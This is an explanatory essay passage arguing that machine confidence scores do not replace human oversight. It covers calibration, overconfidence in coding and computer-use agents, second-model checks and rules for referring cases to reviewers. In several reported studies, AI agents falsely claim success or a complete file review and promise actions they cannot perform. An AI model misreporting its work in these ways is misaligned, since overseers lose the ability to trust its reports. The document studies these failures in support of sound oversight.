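The surprise index shows only that something has changed, and the new simulations show whether the change matters. The change may be for the better. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes a simulated robot crossing a landscape where craters and dust appeared or vanished on the way. The robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished.

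The same paper reports a test of whether reassessment improved results. The robot attempted 100 deliveries under each method and chose among three destinations. When the obstacles did not move, a single assessment at the start worked as well as the event-triggered algorithm. When they moved after the start, the robot completed significantly more deliveries with the event-triggered algorithm because it could switch to a safer destination. No person took part, so the experiment shows that reassessment improved the robot's own decisions but not whether it helps human oversight.

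The 2024 tests used a real robot in a laboratory and a simulated one, with 20 runs in each condition. For the real robot, the index averaged 0.91 when its simulator included sandbags on the route, 0.60 when the simulator left them out, and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the path.

The threshold determines how often the robot reassesses its confidence, from never at 0 to almost constantly at 1. Conlon and colleagues found that higher thresholds made the reported confidence more accurate but used more computing time. They suggest that a Mars rover might need a high threshold to catch unexpected events early, while a food delivery robot might need a lower one to avoid delays. If the predicted spread is accurate, 5% of checks on each measurement will fall below 0.05 by chance, even when nothing is wrong. Conlon and colleagues put a minimum on the predicted spread, which reduces needless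 reassessments but also makes small deviations harder to detect.

They then ran ten demonstrations with an operator. Each time, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path, the index dropped and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The operator took over, drove around the box with a game controller and handed control back. The robot reassessed, reported "very good confidence" and finished the journey. The operator was Conlon, the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the parts work together but not that they would help an ordinary supervisor.

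The box also carried a printed tag that let the robot's camera identify it. Without the tag, the index would still have fallen once the robot stopped moving as predicted. But the new simulations might have shown a clear path, and the robot might have reported good confidence while stuck.

*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, 2025) later applied the outcome score to an uncrewed aircraft and found that the score reflected changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve its mission.

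### Confidence in language models and agents

A language model usually has no simulator to predict whether its answer will be right, so researchers estimate its confidence in other ways.

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to prompt it to include a percentage, such as 90%, with its answer. This works with any model, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it may have little to do with how often the model is right.

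A language model's confidence can also be estimated from its internal probabilities. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Averaging these over an answer gives a rough measure of confidence. But the same fact can be worded in many ways, so a correct answer can have a low probability just because another wording was equally likely.

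Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence in an answer regardless of how the answer is worded. A researcher asks the model the same question ten times and counts how many answers agree in meaning. If eight do, the confidence score is 80%. This takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will score 100%.

The last approach is to train a separate predictor on past successes and failures. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this for AI agents, which are harder to assess because they work in many steps. An agent that chooses the wrong tool early may carry out every later step smoothly and finish with high confidence in a wrong result. The last step alone would not reveal the mistake.

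Their predictor therefore uses the token probabilities from the whole run. It reduces them to 48 numbers, which describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the beginning and end, and how long the run was. It then combines them in a formula called logistic regression:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Here x is the list of 48 numbers, w gives each one a weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that the result matches the successes and failures as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple formula because labeled runs are expensive to collect. With 100 to 400 examples from one set of questions, the formula had a lower average error than larger neural networks, and its results varied much less. But the method needs token probabilities, which not every AI company provides.

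### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be useful in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate, so that 80% confidence means success in 80% of cases. Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures, whatever the level of the scores. An invented machine that performs 300 tasks shows how far they can come apart:

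| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 95% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The scores rank the tasks well, since the machine succeeds more often when its confidence is higher. But an overseer who took the percentages literally would not check the last group, expecting 10 failures where there are 90. If the overseer instead used only the ranking and checked the 100 lowest-scoring tasks, they would find more than half of all the failures.

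The machine succeeds in 140 of the 300 tasks, so if it stated 47% confidence for every task, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the overseer choose which tasks to check.

Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group the tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In the table the gaps are 19, 45 and 80 percentage points, so the error is 0.48. They often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the table, AUROC is 0.81.

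Zhang and colleagues report both measures for agents answering GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.593 |
| Token probabilities in the last step | 0.424 | 0.614 |
| The same probabilities after rescaling | 0.139 | 0.610 |
| Trained predictor | 0.102 | 0.706 |

Temperature scaling removed about two-thirds of the calibration error but did not improve discrimination. This is expected because it rescales overconfident scores toward more realistic values without using new information about which answers are wrong. The trained predictor uses such information and improved both measures, but it still scored the failure above the success in about three of every ten pairs.

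On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, the predictor's calibration error was only 0.031, but its AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate successes from failures, was 0.644. When a machine fails at nearly every task, a predictor can be well calibrated just by giving every task a low score. An organization that plans to use confidence scores to choose cases for review should ask for the AUROC as well as the calibration error.

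The calibration of the robot's outcome score is harder to judge because "very good confidence" has no success rate attached. Someone must first decide how often a robot with that score should succeed.

### How confidence reports affect operators

Even an accurate score helps oversight only if people act on it sensibly. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested this online with 155 participants. Each person guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. Participants could also abandon the task. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could knock the robot off course only when it was driving itself.

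In some tasks the robot displayed a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", and in others it gave no report. The computer based this sentence on 100 simulations of the task for some participants and picked it at random for others, to imitate a robot that is bad at self-assessment. The robots also differed in how well they drove, and the poor drivers moved at random about half the time.

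People failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues report an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. But their chi-squared of 19.8 across 904 tasks gives a V of about 0.15, a fairly small effect. The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did several, so the result is less certain than it looks.

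More participants abandoned the task when the robot gave a report, which may explain some of the improvement. Perhaps a report of low confidence led them to expect a difficult course. Abandoning the task was sensible, since participants lost three bonus points for abandoning it and five for failing. It would also be sensible with an expensive robot, although the delivery would not be made.

The comparison did not include the random reports, so it does not show how much the accuracy of the reports mattered. The genuine reports also came from simulations of the actual course, while the participants could see only the area around the robot and the parts they had already explored. A real robot might lack this advantage, because it would not have a complete map of unfamiliar terrain to simulate.

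The reports had little effect on how much people said they trusted the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability rose slightly, but the increases could have been due to chance. By contrast, better driving raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation.

For oversight, it is more important that people rely on the robot at the right times than that they trust it more. The researchers measured reliance by the balance between the robot's actions and the person's:

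control proportion = (robot actions − human actions) / (robot actions + human actions).

The value is 1 if the robot does all the driving and −1 if the person does. Good reports should raise the value when the robot is competent and lower it when the robot is not. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports that self-assessments did help operators recognize when to rely on the robot and choose a suitable level of autonomy. This later paper may describe the same experiment as the earlier one, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

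The 2022 experiment did not measure workload, although reducing it is one of the main reasons to want self-assessment. In 2023 Conlon and colleagues suggested that self-assessment might lower workload, but only as a hypothesis for future tests. They have since run a study, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, in which 21 people divided their attention between a real robot and other tasks. This is much closer to a busy overseer's situation, but the project's web page still gave no results in February 2026.

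*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) compares robots that ask for help when an action fails with robots under full human control and robots that work alone. Participants used each type to clear trash for 25 minutes and then filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Everyone started with full human control and finished with the autonomous robots, so practice or tiredness could explain a difference in their scores.

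*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compares ways of sharing control of a remotely operated robot. The RI mode (probably "robot initiative") made the work more efficient and reduced the operators' workload but weakened their situation awareness. The HI mode (probably "human initiative") improved situation awareness but was less efficient. The study did not test confidence reports. Still, if robots that decide when to involve a person have the same effect, their requests for help will reach people who are less busy but also less aware of the situation.

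## Why a machine's self-assessment does not replace a human overseer

There are four separate arguments against letting a machine run alone and involving a person only when its confidence is low:

1. A self-assessment depends on the machine's own model and on the signals its designers chose to monitor, so an error outside both raises no alarm.
2. Measured self-assessments are overconfident.
3. Confidence in a task does not settle how much risk is acceptable.
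4. Someone must have the authority to stop the system and be answerable for its use.

Better engineering could weaken the arguments about missed errors and overconfidence, but the arguments about acceptable risk and authority would apply even to a perfectly calibrated machine.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Conlon's laboratory robot could identify the cardboard box in its path only because the box carried a printed tag. Industrial instruments can also miss hazards. Hallsworth recalls in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident an indicator showed a valve as closed when it was stuck open. At the Texas City refinery in 2005, faulty level indicators failed to show that a tower was overfilling. A confidence score calculated from those readings would also have been wrong.

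Hallsworth argues that expert supervisors know instruments can mislead and notice when readings don't fit together. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw alarms reporting an American nuclear attack and correctly judged them false. But operators in the control rooms at Three Mile Island and Texas City failed to catch misleading readings. A person can correct a false reading only if they have something else to compare it with, so an overseer who sees only the machine's own display will miss the same errors the machine does.

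Language models have a similar problem when they check their own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged in a fresh session whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judging model had produced it.

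Even when a model worked through the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it reached the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time, since a model that misreads an image once will usually misread it again.

Jin and colleagues reduced these errors by making the check more specific. The model first identifies a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looks for that detail in a fresh session without seeing either answer. Models accepted wrong answers less often, by 14.6 percentage points, than with the best method that only hid the answer. All six models tested were small, so larger ones may do better.

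A model can also be wrong about what it is able to do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested AI assistants on requests they had no means to carry out, such as setting a reminder. In 45.9% of responses, four open-weight models (whose parameters are public) promised to do the task or claimed they had done it. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rarely did this.

An outside check can expose an AI agent's false claims of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied AI customer-service agents whose results could be compared with a database. The agents wrongly claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks may have differed in other ways, so the result does not prove that the independent check caused the lower rate.

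The simulated customer was itself a program, so the argument from blind spots supports a check that uses separate information, which could come from a person, a database or a second sensor.

### Overconfidence in coding agents

The second argument is easier to test, because researchers can compare an agent's predictions with its results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) reports such a comparison for three models on 100 programming tasks. After an agent had written a patch (a proposed change to the code), another session of the same model read it and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a second version, the reviewer had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

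| Model | Actual success | Predicted after ordinary review | Predicted after bug search | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved. Their scores were also not much better than guessing at separating good patches from bad ones. The AUROC values, which measure this separation, are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex under ordinary review, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

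High confidence would be dangerous in practice when a model's estimates poorly distinguish working patches from failed ones. Under ordinary review, 72% of the success estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher. An organization that automatically accepted patches at or above that level would have accepted most of the failed ones.

Asking for bugs reduced this share to 45%. In one case, an ordinary review gave a small change to a library catalog an 85% chance of success, but the change failed. The bug search had lowered the estimate to 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

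For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug search lowered confidence about equally for good and bad patches. The scores became more realistic but no more useful for choosing which patches to check. For the other two models, confidence fell more for bad patches, although the difference could be due to chance. The bug search also cost more, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

More information did not reliably improve the predictions. Estimates made before any work began had slightly higher AUROCs than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. Estimates made during the work were not much better as warnings, because Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, both successful and failed.

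These programming tasks were hard, and overconfidence grows with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34%, but their true chance of being right was under 10%.

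A likely explanation is that confidence falls as cases get harder, but less than accuracy does. The overseer therefore gets too few calls for help on hard cases and too many on easy ones.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models are still overconfident, though to varying degrees. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports an October 2026 test in which three models predicted their success on computer tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, the strongest, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The other two, both small, were off by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

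A November 2026 study found a much larger gap in mathematics, but also a more useful ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They later excluded 13 that had already been solved or had faulty wording. The model's average confidence on the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%).

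The AUROC was 0.714, so the model tended to give higher confidence to the problems it went on to solve. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% confidence, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have been wise to start with those 17 but ignore the confidence percentages.

The way the model chose its problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because selecting problems by their estimated chance of success favors those where the estimate is too high. The ranking result is also based on only nine solutions, some of them to closely related problems.

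An agent's written report can mislead an overseer even when it gives no confidence score. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files, then compared their final reports with logs of the files they had opened. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, even though a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

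In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The agents had the information they needed to report accurately, because their own logs showed which files they had opened.

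There is less evidence on the Gemini 4 generation. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a task in which Gemini 4 had to make a simulated robot sit on a couch. The agent reported that the robot was seated, but the simulator recorded a failure. A single case cannot show how common such errors are.

### Recalibration on past outcomes

If a machine succeeds in only 40% of the cases where its confidence score is 80%, an organization can correct this overconfidence by displaying 40% instead. Platt scaling, a common way to do this, fits a smooth curve from confidence scores to past success rates.

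Platt scaling, like temperature scaling, corrects the percentages without improving the ranking. Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was still 0.58, so most of the corrected scores must have been close to the overall success rate of 35%. Recalibration would be more useful for the mathematical conjectures, where the original ranking was better.

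The correction can also go wrong when conditions change. In an invented example, a machine states high confidence in 80% of the tasks it will complete successfully and 40% of those it will fail. While it succeeds in 70% of all tasks, a high-confidence result is right 82% of the time:

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.82.

The organization therefore displays "82%" for high-confidence results. Then harder cases arrive, and the overall success rate falls to 30%. Only 46% of high-confidence results are now right, but the display still shows 82%. The machine has not changed, and the organization will not discover the problem until it checks enough new outcomes.

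*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes an automated judge of freelance work that accepted too many projects by newer AI models. The Center set the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate matched that of human evaluators, who had accepted 3.3% of projects by older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of projects by the newer GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models well, but its acceptance rates were two to three times the human rates.

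One reason was that judging the work required skills the judge lacked. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice.

Recalibration also needs reliable data on outcomes, and a lot of it when failures are rare. If an organization checks 3,000 cases and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. In many fields, people have to do this checking, so recalibration changes the work of human overseers but doesn't eliminate it.

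### Training agents to predict failure

Training can teach an agent to give better estimates in the first place. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small language model state its confidence at every step of a text-based household game. The training rewarded it according to the eventual result:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This rule makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of success is 20%, an agent that always states 20% earns 0.84 on average, while one that states 90% earns only 0.35.

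Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this reduction came from the model learning that failure was common and lowering its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. But it also got better at telling successes from failures, with the AUROC in the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

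The agent got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Knowing which tasks it would fail could help an organization decide what to give the agent, but an overseer would still have little warning that a normally reliable agent was failing on a particular attempt. In a second game, the trained agent showed some ability to tell good attempts from bad ones early on. Hathidara tested only small models in simple environments. A trained predictor, like a recalibrated score, can also still fail when its tasks change.

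### Checks by a second model

A different model can catch errors that the original model repeats. How much it helps depends on its accuracy and on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would be accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% would be.

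Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example above, reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers shared errors to 8.2%, whereas reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers them to 6.8%. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore help more than choosing one from another company.

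A consistency check can detect some errors that two models share, even if the right answers are unknown. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. But the check misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that an AI model had produced. One review by the same model in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. This is an improvement, but the mixed pair still missed more than two-fifths of the errors. It was also not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's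 ability rather than from using a different model.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, which gives more reason for optimism. Even a low overlap can reflect shared weaknesses, however, because two checkers that each made random errors in 10% of cases would share only about 5% of their combined errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

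The confident language that misleads people can also mislead AI checkers. Advani gave five AI judges the records of customer-service tasks and asked whether the agent had succeeded. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task requirements, because the judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple program trained on word patterns and known outcomes reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen before. This program would need little computing power, but it must be trained on reliable records of outcomes from the kind of work it will monitor.

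### Deciding what risk is acceptable

Suppose all these methods succeed, and a perfectly calibrated program reports 95% confidence that a head scan shows no bleed. The hospital still has to decide whether a radiologist should read such scans.

Whether a radiologist should read a scan that a program has marked as clear depends on how bad a missed bleed is compared with the time spent on a reading. If a miss is H times as bad, and a radiologist would catch every bleed, then skipping the reading makes sense only when the program's confidence that there is no bleed is above 1 − 1/H. The threshold is 95% for H = 20 and 99.9% for H = 1,000. The program's success rate doesn't determine the right value of H. A patient and a hospital manager might choose very different values without either being wrong about the scan.

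The average error rate also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Two hiring programs could be equally accurate overall while one makes most of its mistakes on applicants whose first language is not English. Whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness, which a confidence score does not measure.

One reply is that people can make these judgments in advance. A hospital could agree on a threshold and program it into the system, much as Israelsen and colleagues let a person choose the minimum standard for a robot's task. This is a good reply for cases the hospital anticipated. People still have to set the threshold and revise it when circumstances change, but they don't have to apply it to every scan themselves.

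Another reply is that machines can ask when they are unsure what people want. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents give one score for confidence in their next action and another for uncertainty about the request. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may be able to buy one but not have been told the size or color. If its uncertainty about the request is above a threshold, it asks the user.

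Matsnev tested this method with five models on tasks where half the requests lacked important details. On one set of tasks, it improved the agents' decisions about when to ask by 73% compared with a single confidence score, on a measure that combined missed and unnecessary questions. But the user still has to provide the answer, and in high-risk settings the user may not be the person at risk. For example, someone who orders a fast delivery can't consent on behalf of the pedestrians along the route.

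### Authority to stop the system

The fourth argument is that a person who decides the risk is too high must be able to suspend the system regardless of how much confidence it reports, because the most dangerous failures are those in which the system reports high confidence and is wrong.

As Bainbridge argued, automatic shutdown makes sense where stopping is simple and inexpensive, and it may act much faster than a person. But designers have to specify in advance the conditions that trigger it, so it can miss the same problems as a self-assessment. Someone also has to decide when to turn the system back on.

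Being answerable for a decision is harder to automate, because it means explaining the decision to the people it affected, accepting criticism or punishment for it, and putting things right. A confidence score can be part of the explanation, but a machine cannot pay compensation or lose a professional license. Legal liability is separate, because the law may hold a company responsible even if no individual did anything wrong.

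This argument is about how institutions should work, so accuracy tests cannot settle it. Someone in a company has to decide whether to keep using the system after an accident, even if good insurance lets the company compensate victims without naming an individual overseer. The person who decides could be a senior manager who never sees an individual output.

An overseer's authority also needs to match their responsibility. Hallsworth writes that people who feel they have no control over outcomes lose motivation and feel less responsible for them. Blaming overseers who have no real control may therefore make the oversight worse, and Sterz and colleagues argue that it is also unfair.

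### When the machine is more accurate than the person

The most serious objection to human oversight is that people are sometimes worse at the task than the machine. In the Stockholm head-scan study, for example, the best program found more bleeds than the first human reader. If a less accurate person can overrule a more accurate machine, safety may suffer.

People can also be worse than an AI at checking an AI's work. *GAUGE* (2026) describes an AI math tutor that helped a user work out how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor gave 165, but the correct total is 330, because each player makes 30 passes. The user rated the session 10 out of 10, while an AI checker, Claude Opus 4.8, rated it 1 out of 7.

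In another *GAUGE* example, both kinds of checker failed. A shopping agent claimed to have changed all of a customer's pending T-shirt orders but had left one unchanged. The AI checker gave it full marks, and a human panel gave it 5.5 out of 7. Only a comparison with the required result exposed the failure. Individual examples like these don't show which kind of checker is better in general.

Whether human review improves accuracy depends on which outputs people overturn. Suppose a machine is right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share h of its wrong outputs but also overturns a share f of its correct ones. The change in accuracy is

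(1 − a)h − af.

If a machine is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct outputs, accuracy falls to 93.25%. If the reviewer overturns only 1% of correct outputs, accuracy rises to about 97%. At 95% machine accuracy, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. At 99%, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

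A reviewer can meet this condition even if they are less accurate than the machine when working alone, because they may know something about the patient that is not in the scan or make different kinds of errors from the machine. But the condition becomes harder to meet as machines improve, so an organization should test whether its reviewers meet it. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but an organization might accept lower overall accuracy if review prevents the most harmful errors.

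The objection can therefore show that people need not review every output, but not that they should give up authority over the system. A hospital can let an accurate program read some scans alone while people decide which scans those are, what error rate is acceptable and when to withdraw the program. People can make these decisions even if they are no better than the program at reading scans, provided they have good evidence about its performance.

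Evidence of whether a system is getting worse has to come from something other than its own confidence. Even where reviewing every output does more harm than good, someone or something still has to check enough outputs against reality to provide that evidence.

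## Choosing which cases a person reviews, and how many

If people do not review every output, the organization has to decide which cases to refer, that is, to send from the machine to a person for decision. The referral rate is the share of all cases referred. For a single case, the rule is simply to refer it when the harm from not reviewing it would outweigh the burden of reviewing it. The choice is harder when reviewers have limited time, and harder still when each review makes the next one less reliable.

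### The referral rule

Suppose a machine's output is wrong with probability p, and acting on a wrong output does harm L. Accepting the output without review then has an expected cost of pL. A review costs c in the person's time, and the decision is still wrong afterwards with probability h, so the expected cost of reviewing is c + hL. Reviewing is cheaper when pL is greater than c + hL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

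refer the case when p > h + c / L.

For example, suppose a wrong decision does 1,000 units of harm and a review counts as 5. A perfect reviewer (h = 0) should see every case with more than a 0.5% chance of error, while a reviewer who errs 10% of the time should see only cases above 10.5%. For a case with a 5% chance of error, a perfect review reduces the average harm from 50 units without review to 5, but a review by the less reliable person raises it to 105.

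Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves an equivalent rule for programs that read invoices and bank statements. The paper is purely theoretical, but its conclusion is useful in practice. Lonkar concludes that using one confidence threshold for every field is generally wrong, because harm, review cost and reviewer skill differ from field to field. A misplaced decimal point in a payment does more damage than a misspelled word in its description, so a person should check the payment amount even when the chance of error is much lower.

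The value of h is easy to get wrong. It is the chance of error after the review, which can be much lower than the person's error rate when working alone, because a reviewer who sees the machine's output may leave most correct outputs as they are. Suppose a reviewer corrects 90% of wrong outputs and overturns 1% of correct ones. For a case with a 5% chance of error,

h = 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 1.45%.

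With the same costs as before, this reviewer should see every case above about 1.6%, even if they would get 10% of cases wrong without the machine.

The rule also needs p to be calibrated, because an overconfident machine will keep cases that a good reviewer should see.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

In 1970, C. K. Chow analyzed recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The rule now called Chow's rule rejects an input when the system's confidence is too low to justify the risk of an error. It matches the referral rule for a perfect reviewer, where only c / L matters.

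Selective classification, which Geifman and El-Yaniv applied to neural networks in 2017, describes the same choice with two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases the machine decides by itself, and selective risk is its average loss, such as its error rate, on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold never increases coverage and usually lowers selective risk, but Lonkar points out that the lower risk isn't guaranteed, because the machine can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

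Neither approach considers how good the person is at the cases the machine gives up. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, does. The system trains on people's decisions as well as the right answers, so it can learn which cases people handle better. In a simple version, training tries to minimize the average of

g × [machine is wrong] + (1 − g) × [person is wrong],

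where g is the probability that the machine decides the case, and each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The best choice for each case is whoever is less likely to be wrong. This is the referral rule with no review cost and with a value of h that varies from case to case. A radiologist who is excellent at spotting fractures but poor at spotting small bleeds would get the fractures.

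Later versions leave an existing AI model unchanged and learn only which cases to refer to a person. This suits an organization that buys its AI from a supplier and can't retrain it. Another method, DeCCaF, assigns cases to several reviewers with different skills and limits how many each one receives.

### Review budgets

The referral rule looks at one case at a time, so it can refer more cases than anyone could review. A review budget sets a limit. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show how to spend it. For each case, calculate the expected saving from review:

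saving = pL − (c + hL).

An organization can then refer cases in order of savings, largest first, until the budget runs out or the next review would cost more than it saves. Each additional review saves no more than the one before, so doubling the number of reviewers achieves less than twice as much.

If the budget is a quota rather than a maximum, such as a requirement to review exactly half of all cases, staff will have to review some cases where the expected saving is negative. If h, L and c are the same for every case, the order of review depends only on p, so a score that ranks cases well is enough to fill the budget. But deciding when to stop before the budget runs out requires calibrated probabilities.

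Lonkar suggests limiting reviewers' hours instead of the number of cases when some reviews take much longer than others. If no threshold keeps both the error rate and the workload within their limits, the system is not ready to work without a person checking every case. Relaxing the limits after seeing the test results would defeat the purpose of setting them. Even a well-chosen daily limit does not prevent queues when many requests arrive at once, as they can from a fleet of vehicles.

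*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) uses "budget" in another sense, to mean a limit on how often a system consults experts while it is learning whom to ask. The paper's method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the usual consultations. This makes a referral system cheaper to build, but it doesn't limit the number of cases reviewers receive once the system is running.

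An organization can also start from the reliability it needs and work out how much review that takes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that audit patient records, for instance by checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gives a verdict and a confidence level, and a referral policy determines which audits a clinician checks. The method searches for the policy that requires the least clinician review while meeting the reliability target, then tests it on cases that were not used to choose it.

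Two of the 16 agents tested were almost equally accurate without human review, with GPT-5.4 right in 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 in every 1,000. An agent whose wrong verdicts are easier to pick out needs less review, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much work an agent will create for its overseers.

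### Why the riskiest case is not always the best one to review

Review is useful only if the person can do better than the machine, and the cases that are hardest for the machine may be hard for people too. So the cases with the highest chance of error may not be the best ones to review first.

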